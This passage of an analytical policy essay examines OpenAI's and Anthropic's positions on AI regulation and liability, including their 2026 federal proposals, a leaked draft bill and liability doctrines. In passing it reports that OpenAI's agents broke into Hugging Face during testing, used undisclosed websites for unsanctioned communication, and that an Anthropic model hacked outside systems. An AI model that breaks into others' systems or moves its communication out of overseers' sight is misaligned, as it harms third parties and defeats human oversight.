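OpenAI and Anthropic still disagreed about enforcement. In July, OpenAI endorsed a Massachusetts bill that was weaker than the version Anthropic had backed, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Anthropic's preferred version required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, with public reports, and let the state attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. Axios found none of these provisions in the version OpenAI endorsed, although OpenAI later said it supported independent audits in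 the Massachusetts legislation.

In August, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter security requirements. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had lobbied against the same law a year earlier.

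On 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned. He wanted the rules to cover only the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable models. He also proposed that if a model breaks into another organisation's protected systems during development, the developer should have to tell that organisation promptly in writing. The proposal doesn't mention liability, but a victim that received such a notice would know whom to sue.

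OpenAI endorsed four California bills on a Wednesday, after the legislature had already passed them, and said it had reconsidered some of them because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. Governor Newsom signed two of the bills that same day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), so OpenAI's support for those two came too late to make much difference.

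The other large technology companies have been less consistent in calling for regulation or less willing to accept it. Microsoft proposed licences for highly capable models in May 2023, around the same time as Altman. Meta opposed SB 1047 and in 2025 refused to sign the European code of practice that OpenAI signed. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the developers, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes new AI laws. In December 2025 he said that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt.

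### One rule in place of many

OpenAI's dislike of differing state laws is the most consistent theme in its requests, appearing in the 2024 letter, both 2025 submissions and the call for reverse federalism. The practical case for a single rule is reasonable, because fifty reporting deadlines and fifty definitions of an incident would cost a developer money without making anyone safer.

A company that mainly wanted uniformity would support a strict federal law that replaced the state ones. A company that mainly wanted fewer rules would be content to see the state laws removed with nothing binding in their place. OpenAI's March 2025 proposal fits a desire for fewer rules, because the federal scheme it offered was voluntary. Its September 2026 call for mandatory rules fits a desire for uniformity. Anthropic also prefers federal law, but it backed state laws in California, New York and Illinois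 when Congress didn't act, so having some rule seems to matter more to it than uniformity.

Political donations complicate OpenAI's case. Super PACs are American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a super PAC network backed by figures from OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. Anthropic has given $40 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulation, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026).

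The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primary elections, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress and lost in June. The figures come from The Intercept's analysis of campaign records, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which also found that an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors had supplied much of Leading the Future's money. Those donors are not the company, but they have a large stake in it, and they paid for a campaign against Bores, whose law OpenAI says it has supported. Legislators considering similar bills may give more weight to that campaign than to OpenAI's endorsement.

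The spending may have backfired. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described AI super PACs changing tactics in the face of hostility from voters in both parties, and reported that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Most of the Republicans the super PACs backed in November lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

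### Equal costs, or higher costs for rivals

Safety work takes money and time. If one developer spends two months testing a model and its competitor spends a week, the competitor reaches customers first, so each has a reason to cut back even if both would prefer to test properly. A law that binds both removes the advantage of cutting back. Anthropic gave this reason for endorsing SB 53, saying that without the law, developers might reduce their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

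If this is the real motive, a company should ask for rules that match what it already does and that bind competitors of its own size. SB 53 fits well, since Anthropic said the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Anthropic's endorsement is therefore weak evidence of any wider public spirit, because obeying the law would require little change from the company. OpenAI's request of August 2026 also fits this motive. OpenAI had just added safeguards that, by its own account, brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it then asked California to require similar work from others.

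Critics see these requests as regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves, often by making it harder for smaller competitors to enter. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has made the charge as well. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Critics can also cite OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom, in which the company wrote of compliance burdens that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

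But OpenAI wrote that sentence to argue for exempting small companies, and exemptions are the companies' best answer. Amodei replied to Sacks that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53's revenue threshold exempts smaller companies from its main duties. Lehane similarly said in September 2026 that federal requirements shouldn't apply to startups or researchers far from the frontier. A company trying to crush startups would probably oppose such thresholds, and neither company has.

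Even with the thresholds, a rule can hurt a rival of any size if it suits one business model better than another. Some developers release open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Amodei has argued that these are harder to keep safe, since the developer can't withdraw access or update the safeguards afterwards. The difference is real, but the argument is also convenient for a company that sells access to closed models, and Sacks's criticism in July 2026 was partly about this. In reply, OpenAI told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models is "not an argument against openness". It wants open models within a national framework but has not explained how that would work.

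Whether regulation would favour closed developers over open ones depends on the particular rule. OpenAI's proposal to monitor models during training would burden both, because both control their models at that stage. A law requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model after release would exclude open-weight developers almost by definition. In 2024 Anthropic said that regulation should neither favour nor disfavour open models except where uniform tests showed a difference in risk. Support for a law that ignored such tests would be good evidence of regulatory capture.

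Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals could create a "moat" against newcomers and could also be needed for safety. He may well be right about both. A rule that raises rivals' costs can still be worthwhile if it requires a useful precaution, and legislators can judge the precaution without knowing what the company hopes to gain.

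### The antitrust waiver

The suspicion of self-interest is stronger when companies want to make rules together. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement between AI companies to delay stronger models might break that law. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that rival developers could discuss safety without that risk. Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver, and in his September statement, Lehane promised to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards with or without government support.

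On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders, by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, had in effect agreed to one, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Even if the suit fails, it gives some support to Amodei's claim that the legal risk is real.

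An antitrust waiver would be a small safe harbour, and it would be hard to keep companies to its stated purpose. When companies discuss when a model is too dangerous to release, they are also discussing when each of them will release its products, and the customers who want those products take no part. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know which conversations are safe, and customers could still sue over the rest. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, so the two sides may be closer than the word "waiver" suggests.

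### Trust before a stock listing

OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to go public. Investors dislike scandals and unpredictable law, and a company that asks for rules looks more responsible than one that resists them. Lehane openly gives public trust as a reason for regulation, writing that technical leadership will matter little if people don't trust AI enough to adopt it. Amodei argues that people are worried because the risks are real, and he rejects the view, which he says is popular in the industry, that AI has a public relations problem.

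If reputation were the main motive, companies should ask for rules after embarrassments, and the requests should burden them little. OpenAI's recent requests did follow embarrassments. Its August request came a month after the Hugging Face break-in, and its September statement came after Reuters had reported that its agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unsanctioned communication. On the day of that statement, Anthropic disclosed its fourth case of a model hacking outside systems during testing. But the listings can't explain Altman's 2023 testimony or Anthropic's 2024 letters, which came long before them.

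Lobbying has grown as the listings approach. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, 23 per cent more than in the first (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). In the first quarter, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). The older technology companies still spend much more, as these second-quarter figures from Stan and the campaign group Issue One show.

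| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Meta again spent the most on lobbying in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the watchdog group POGO. POGO's growth rates imply that the three companies spent roughly $6.1 million in the second quarter, but their figures in the table add up to $4.4 million, so the two sets of numbers shouldn't be joined into one series.

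These sums show that the companies care about federal policy, but not which policies they support. Across the whole economy, lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Much of the work has little to do with safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic told Congress that they lobbied on subjects including copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement. Anthropic also lobbied on export controls and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Disclosure forms give the subject of a meeting but not what the lobbyist asked for, so the companies' positions on particular bills are better evidence of what they want.

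### Concern about the risk itself

The companies say they ask for regulation because they are worried. Anthropic says on its policy page that the industry alone shouldn't govern a technology moving this fast. If that concern drives a company's requests, those requests should become stricter as the danger becomes clearer, whatever the political mood, and the company should accept rules that burden it.

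Anthropic's later position fits its earlier one fairly well. In August 2024 it said that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, and gave aerospace as an example of an industry where they work. Less than two years later its CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed rules modelled on aviation that would let the government block Anthropic's own releases. He says Anthropic was cautious earlier because laws written too soon would probably have missed the most important risks. He also admits that weaker measures "felt like all that was possible" at the time, so political convenience played some part. In the meantime, Anthropic sold increasingly capable models under the lighter rules it had asked for.

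OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with steady concern. Between 2023 and 2025 its models became much more capable, yet it went from asking for licences to asking for a voluntary scheme. The main change was in the government, which by then disliked regulation. OpenAI asked for mandatory rules again in 2026, after a jump in capability and a loss of control over its agents. Sincere alarm could explain that request, but so could a wish to repair its reputation.

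Accepting liability would be a more expensive way for a company to show concern than asking for audits it already conducts, because the company would have to pay if its judgement turned out to be wrong. In 2024 Anthropic offered something close to this for catastrophes, in exchange for less supervision beforehand. In 2025 OpenAI asked for liability protection in exchange for voluntary cooperation.

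## What do OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 proposals say about liability?

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed plan for federal AI law in June 2026. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing confidentially with congressional offices. All three would put duties on the largest developers, but they differ on how much protection in court, if any, a developer should get for complying.

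OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on 2 June. It proposes reverse federalism, which would end with Congress displacing the state frontier laws. Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which lists recommended provisions to accompany Amodei's essay on aviation-style regulation. Both are policy papers, so neither company had to draft the exact wording a judge would apply.

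The draft bill has statutory language but is unfinished. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes a 37-page document, last edited on 29 September, with an empty findings section and blanks for the penalties. The draft does not name Anthropic, but a company spokesperson confirmed it and told Politico that it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, later said that the draft left out some of what the company wants. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced much of Cimino's statement and argued with it point by point (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

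| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | Leaked draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The most capable models, with no numerical threshold | Over 10^25 training operations, plus $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Over 10^25 training operations, with a $500 million revenue test |
| Testing | By the developer, and by CAISI before release once it has the capacity | By the developer, with a public risk report every six months | By outside evaluators every 180 days |
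| Outside evaluation | Yearly audit, plus periodic reviews by assessors with CAISI certification | At least one independent evaluator, possibly with a licence | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Incident reports | For deployed models, with no stated deadline | Within 15 days | Within days; evaluators have 72 hours to report an imminent risk |
| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences", with no amounts | Higher for repeat violations and larger global revenue | Amounts blank |
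| Power to stop a model | CAISI can only recommend changes | Several options, through an agency or a court | One federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| State law | Congress displaces state laws on the same frontier risks | Congress displaces only specific functions, and only with a strong federal law | Congress displaces state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
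| Lawsuits | No "blanket safe harbors" | No immunity, safe harbour or presumption for compliance | State common law on liability remains, according to Cimino |

### The word "blanket"

In its blueprint's one sentence on liability, OpenAI writes that liability rules should "preserve accountability for severe harms" and should not include "blanket safe harbors from responsibility". This is a real change from the company's request for liability protection in March 2025, but it rules out only blanket safe harbours. A blanket safe harbour would protect a developer from nearly every claim once the developer joined some scheme. A conditional one might protect only developers that had passed their yearly audit, and only when a criminal had misused the model. OpenAI could oppose the blanket version and still lobby for a conditional one that would defeat the hospital's claim. This is plausible, since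 OpenAI at first backed the liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444.

The word "severe" is also unclear. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique with the same title as the blueprint, Khan (2026) points out that OpenAI never defines severe risk, although its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on it. Elsewhere in the blueprint, OpenAI uses the term for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. If "severe harms" means the same kind of event, OpenAI has promised nothing about an attack like the one on the hospital. "Accountability" is ambiguous too, because a government fine would hold the developer accountable in some sense without compensating the hospital.

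Khan, who wrote the critique for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, regards liability as the backstop that would create consequences for breaching the blueprint's other obligations. OpenAI offers liability as a single principle and leaves legislators to turn it into a workable standard. Judging by the blueprint, OpenAI has dropped its request for broad protection and hasn't said what narrower protection it would accept.

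### Compliance as a defence

Anthropic is much more specific. Under its framework, compliance with a federal regime should not "itself confer immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. Suppose Congress enacted the framework, and the developer whose model helped the intruder had run every required test. The hospital could still sue for negligence on the same terms as any other plaintiff. Anthropic rules out only automatic protection for compliance, so the developer could show the jury its test results as evidence of care. The jury wouldn't have to find them persuasive.

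The sentence covers only compliance with a federal regime, so a state could reward compliance with its own safety law without contradicting Anthropic's words. The lines on preemption just before it raise a harder problem. Anthropic wants Congress to displace state law only in specific functions, such as testing models for catastrophic risk, and says that outside those functions federal law should not preempt "state statutory or common-law claims". The hospital's best argument may be that a reasonable developer would have tested the model's hacking ability more thoroughly. The developer's lawyers could reply that this is a claim about testing, which Congress has reserved for the federal government.

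The hospital would probably have the stronger argument, since the sentence on compliance makes little sense if compliant developers can't be sued over their testing. A statute would still need to allow such suits expressly. Cimino defended preemption as a normal part of American law, citing federal rules for high-risk medical devices and the Atomic Energy Act. Both restrict state regulators in similar ways, but they treat injured people differently. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk device bars most state-law damages claims about its safety, because a jury's verdict would impose a state requirement much as a regulation would. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court allowed a state-law damages award against a nuclear company even though only the federal government regulates nuclear safety.

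The reasoning in *Riegel* applies more readily to OpenAI's blueprint. OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks", and that sentence makes no exception for damages claims. Khan expects the phrase to cause years of litigation over the boundary between frontier safety and ordinary consumer protection. A developer facing a large negligence claim would have a strong incentive to contest that boundary.

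### Lawsuits under the leaked draft

Cimino says the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability" and favours state powers where its language is ambiguous. He also says its thresholds for blocking a model don't absolve companies of liability. On his account, the hospital and the patient's family would keep their negligence claims. But his phrase is less precise than the framework's sentence, because a statute can preserve common-law claims and still specify how much weight courts should give to compliance.

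States would also keep their consumer protection and privacy laws, according to Rijo. Attorneys general have relied mainly on consumer protection law against OpenAI, but they often ask for court orders as well as money. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the draft would stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. A California judge could therefore make a developer pay for a past attack but couldn't take the model offline on the grounds that it might help cause a catastrophe.

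In California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the draft might allow an order to improve the isolation of test environments, but an order to stop running a particular model until OpenAI had done so would look much more like a suspension. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting the development of frontier models.

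### Records a plaintiff could use

If lawsuits are still allowed, the regulatory duties in these proposals would help plaintiffs by creating evidence. OpenAI's blueprint would require a developer to publish what CAISI found in its evaluation and how the developer responded. If CAISI had recommended closer monitoring of hacking requests and the developer had declined, the hospital could show a jury that recommendation.

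Anthropic's framework would produce more documentation. Every six months, a developer would have to report what its models can do in each risk category, what safeguards it has and how much risk remains. The public version of the report should let an outsider reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the developer's information. An independent evaluator would then publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer's main claims. The developer would also have to name a corporate officer responsible for its safety framework and certify each year that it had followed that framework. The hospital could use these documents to argue that the attack was foreseeable and that the developer knew its safeguards were weak.

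Mandatory reports would partly address Ramakrishnan's worry that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from disclosing dangers, because failing to disclose them would be illegal. A developer could still look less hard for dangers it didn't want to find. The evaluator Anthropic proposes would have access to the developer's most capable models and the right to ask questions, which would provide some check on this.

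Redactions could weaken the record. OpenAI would let companies withhold information to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information, categories Khan calls "broad enough to absorb almost anything". Khan thinks the yearly audit wouldn't fix this because the auditor would check whether a company followed its own framework, not whether its public report was complete. Khan suggests filing an unredacted copy with a regulator. Anthropic's framework goes some way towards this by giving the evaluator the unredacted risk report and asking it to say publicly whether the redactions were appropriate.

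The incident reports would have helped less in the most important case of 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's blueprint covers incidents "involving deployed models", but the agents that broke in came from a test. Anthropic's definition, which closely follows SB 53, also leaves out a break-in that hurts nobody. Anthropic would exempt the reports from public records laws, so a victim might never see them. OpenAI's September proposal to notify any organisation whose systems a model enters is better for victims than either June text.

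Khan doubts that the term "critical safety incident" is ready for a statute. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, and four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. If a court treated a failure to report as evidence of negligence, it would face the same uncertainty about which incidents had to be reported.

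Many harms would go unrecorded because all three texts are mainly about catastrophes. Khan calls OpenAI's narrow definition of safety the most consequential choice in the blueprint because it leaves out fraud, discrimination and privacy. The choice is defensible because catastrophic harm is serious, but it is also convenient for a company with many ordinary customers. The families suing OpenAI in San Francisco over suicides would get little from audits designed around biological weapons and runaway models.

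### Choosing the evaluator

Anthropic's framework and its draft bill differ most clearly on outside evaluators. In June, Anthropic warned of "evaluator shopping", in which a developer hires the evaluator that will demand the least. It suggested that the government rate evaluators, assign the best ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases, and consider licensing them. It also proposed public or pooled funding, so that evaluators wouldn't depend on any one developer for income.

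The draft has much weaker protections. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". Hashim says the draft sets no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators and lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that auditors will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

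Bullock's objection closely resembles one Anthropic itself made four months earlier. The ban on contingent payment would stop a developer from paying only for a favourable report, but not from hiring a more lenient evaluator next time, and evaluators would know that. OpenAI's blueprint is stricter on this point than Anthropic's bill, because under it CAISI would set standards for technical assessments and certify the organisations that carry them out. Khan raises a simpler option. With only about five frontier laboratories to assess, the government could do the work itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry.

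### Who could stop a model

Under OpenAI's blueprint, once CAISI had enough expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop a release. If it missed its statutory deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI could keep pace with every frontier release. That would be hard for such a small agency.

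OpenAI's vague sentence on liability matters more because the evaluator could not block a release. The prospect of paying for the resulting harm is one of the few things that might make a developer hesitate to overrule the evaluator. A safe harbour conditional on completing the evaluation would remove much of that pressure, because it would protect the developer even if CAISI had advised against release.

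Anthropic's framework lists options for enforcement, including ways to stop a model. An agency could act if a developer skipped a required evaluation, used an unqualified or non-independent evaluator, or didn't give the evaluator enough time and access. It could also act if the developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency might fine the developer, forbid further releases until the problem was fixed or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also lists ways to prevent abuse of these powers, such as requiring the agency to go to court for every remedy. In an emergency, though, the agency might be able to impose a temporary order immediately, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

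The draft bill has a narrower procedure:

1. An outside evaluator that finds an imminent risk reports it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.
2. The department petitions a federal court in Washington and makes its own case against the model.
3. The court decides whether the model poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.
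4. If the department succeeds, the court can suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that no other agency or official could suspend a model under the draft. Cimino says the draft doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls, so the two sides may disagree about what those authorities already allow.

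Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", objects that it doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This is the strongest of the specific criticisms, because although a judge could consider that harm anyway, the developer could argue that Congress left it out on purpose.

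Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should apply "a meaningful standard" to guard against abuse. He agreed that the bar mustn't be too high for the power to be used when needed. He cited the handling of urgent workplace and chemical dangers as an example of how to act quickly. Mowshowitz thinks the comparison fails because the harm from an ordinary workplace accident is limited, while some mistakes with frontier AI could be permanent. He also notes that workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer, and he wants something similar for AI, so that a model is taken down before the case is argued. Anthropic's framework had included a provisional order of roughly this kind among its options.

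Cimino also defended the casualty and damage figures by saying that Anthropic took them from California law. SB 53 uses them to determine which risks a large developer must assess and write about, whereas the draft uses them to determine when the government can intervene in an emergency, and also requires someone to show that the danger is imminent. An official might reasonably want to stop a model that could kill 40 people, which is below the threshold. Cimino accepted that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

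Anthropic has reasons to distrust the executive branch. By June it was in court over the Pentagon's decision to treat it as a supply chain risk, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported. Mowshowitz says that the government already blocks models ad hoc, citing Anthropic's Fable 5, and that a formal procedure with quick court review would be better. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company focused on protecting itself from a capricious administration. That fear justifies asking a judge to approve an order, but not letting evaluators certify themselves, which would leave the judge with worse evidence.

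### Replacing state law

OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that federal law could displace some state AI laws, but under different conditions. OpenAI proposes that Congress do this once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Anthropic says Congress should do it only if the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in Anthropic's own framework, and that states should otherwise keep full authority to legislate.

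Khan's main criticism of OpenAI is about timing. A federal statute can displace a state law the day it takes effect, but the federal replacement would need evaluation methods, qualified assessors and a way to measure how far AI is speeding up its own development, and most of this doesn't exist yet. SB 53 is already in force, with its own definitions and penalties. If Congress displaced it too early, developers could spend years without working state or federal rules. Ordinary negligence claims would then be one of the main remaining checks on them, so a bill that displaced state safety laws and also weakened those claims would be especially risky.

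The draft bill would displace state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not state laws on child safety and civil rights. Hashim reports that it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If a state thought the evaluators too lenient, only Congress could impose stricter standards, by passing another law. Hashim finds this indefensible when one of Anthropic's founders thinks AI systems might be able to improve themselves without human help within a year. The bill also fails the test in Anthropic's framework, under which Congress should displace a state function only if it puts something at least as strong in its place.

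Critics found the draft weaker on both evaluators and blocking than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Hashim thought the draft had better provisions on company security, models escaping containment and automated AI research. In response to criticism of preemption, Cimino said Anthropic would add language making clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down its models. He also said that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI bill that doesn't limit regulation at the state or federal level, and that Anthropic needs some of their votes. Mowshowitz accepts that a company will circulate something short of its ideal bill, but thinks this one would have been a bad place to start negotiating.

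### Amodei's account

Amodei addressed the draft in early December, after Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders speak sensibly about safety legislation but that people must now judge the company by its actions. In a post on X, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked to see the framework in legislative language, and that the result was not a complete bill or even a first draft. He took responsibility for two mistakes by Anthropic, which had made the text look like a finished bill and had written the preemption clause too broadly, according to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. Amodei added that he hadn't read the text, because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a law.

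He contrasted this with SB 1047 in 2024, when he personally wrote several alternative structures for the bill and most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and called the governor. This makes it believable that the October draft was a low priority for him. But that is harder to reconcile with the Anthropic spokesperson's statement to Politico in October that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Congressional staff who received the draft had little way of knowing that the chief executive hadn't read it.

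Amodei also went further on state law than Anthropic had in June. He now wants federal rules to act mainly as a floor, so that states can impose stricter ones, according to a Chinese translation of his post published by 凤凰网科技 as *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026). This would also help the hospital, because a developer would find it harder to argue that passing the federal tests proved it had taken reasonable care if Congress wrote its rules as a minimum.

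He listed five measures that Anthropic will support, none of which concerns liability: internal risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, outside evaluators with access similar to employees', waiting periods to slow AI's self-improvement, and a power to delay or block releases on safety grounds. The sentence in Anthropic's June framework is still its clearest commitment on what a developer should gain in court by following the rules.

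## How can following a risk framework limit liability?

In its June framework, Anthropic rejected three legal rewards for compliance: immunity, a safe harbour and a presumption against liability. These differ considerably in strength, and some laws already offer similar protections to companies that follow a recognised risk-management framework. How much such a law protects a company depends on what the risk-management framework requires, who checks that the company followed it, and what a court must conclude under the statute.

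### From a standard to a verdict

The standard could come from a government agency such as NIST, an international standards body, an industry group or the developer itself. The developer then follows the standard, or claims to. A regulator or private certifier might check compliance in advance, as under California's SB 813, but in some schemes nobody checks until a lawsuit begins and the developer has to show a court its records. Finally, a statute specifies what compliance proves.

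Compliance means little if the standard is easy to meet or the developer grades itself, even if the rest of the scheme is strict. Lawyers have argued over the same choices for ordinary software. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) lists among the main open questions who defines the standards, who assesses compliance and what the consequences are. It found little sign of consensus even on whether software liability claims should rest on negligence or product liability.

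### What compliance could prove in the hospital's case

Suppose the developer whose model helped the intruder had a risk framework and followed it. Without a special statute, following it would be evidence of care. The developer would show the jury its test records, the hospital would call an expert to testify that a reasonable developer would have done more, and the jury would decide.

Courts have long treated an industry's habits in this way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and tugboats did not yet generally carry them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. The hospital could make the same argument about AI developers if none of them watched properly for accounts seeking help with hacking.

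A rebuttable presumption is a stronger form of protection. If the developer proved that it had followed the standard, the court would assume it had used reasonable care unless the hospital proved otherwise. The hospital would have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption adds only limited protection. It would matter more if the statute demanded unusually strong proof from the hospital or limited what evidence counts. It also wouldn't help the developer much against a product liability claim unless the statute extended the presumption to defects.

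The statute can also say what defeats the presumption. Under Texas's general product liability law, a manufacturer is presumed not liable if it met mandatory federal safety standards for the product's design. An injured person can overcome this by showing that the standards were inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government. Under a similar rule for AI, the hospital could argue that the standard was written for biological weapons and barely mentioned ransomware. According to the Ohio Legislature's analysts, an AI bill there would create a presumption against liability for personal injury and property damage if a licensed private body had verified the model. The bill also sets out how a plaintiff could rebut that presumption.

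An affirmative defence is stronger, even though the developer has to prove it. If the developer proves that it met the conditions, the hospital loses, however good its evidence that a reasonable company would have taken some further precaution. The trial would therefore be mostly about whether the developer met the standard. The hospital's lawyers would look for a test that the developer described but never ran, or a monitoring system that was off on the night of the attack. It makes sense for the developer to bear the burden of proof because it holds the records.

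With a cap on damages, the hospital has to win its whole case but recovers only part of its loss. If the attack cost $40 million and the cap was $10 million, the hospital or its insurer would bear the other $30 million. A cap is hard to rank against an affirmative defence because it leaves the hospital with some compensation but, if the legislature attached no conditions, may protect a developer that never followed any standard and that a jury has found careless.

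Caps also raise a drafting problem when one product can harm many people. Lawfare examined a proposal to cap a software company's liability at 15 per cent of its revenue. The proposal didn't make clear whether the cap applied to each plaintiff or to all of them together. If 425 large companies used the software and each could recover up to the cap, the total could reach 6,375 per cent of the developer's annual revenue. If the cap covered everyone together, the first few victims to win judgments could take all the money, so everyone would have a reason to sue at once. The same problem would arise if an intruder used one model against 50 hospitals.

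Immunity is the strongest protection because a judge can dismiss the suit at the start. The hospital might then never see the conversation logs or internal messages that would show what went wrong. Legislators usually attach conditions or exceptions to immunity, as the sponsors of Illinois's SB 3444 and the federal RISE Act did. A common exception is for gross negligence, meaning an extreme lack of care. To use that exception, the hospital would have to allege something much worse than an ordinary mistake, possibly before seeing any of the developer's documents.

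### Standards a court could apply

Under a presumption or a defence, a judge or jury must decide whether the developer followed the standard. That is easy if the standard requires a particular test by a particular date, but hard if it requires the developer to manage risk appropriately.

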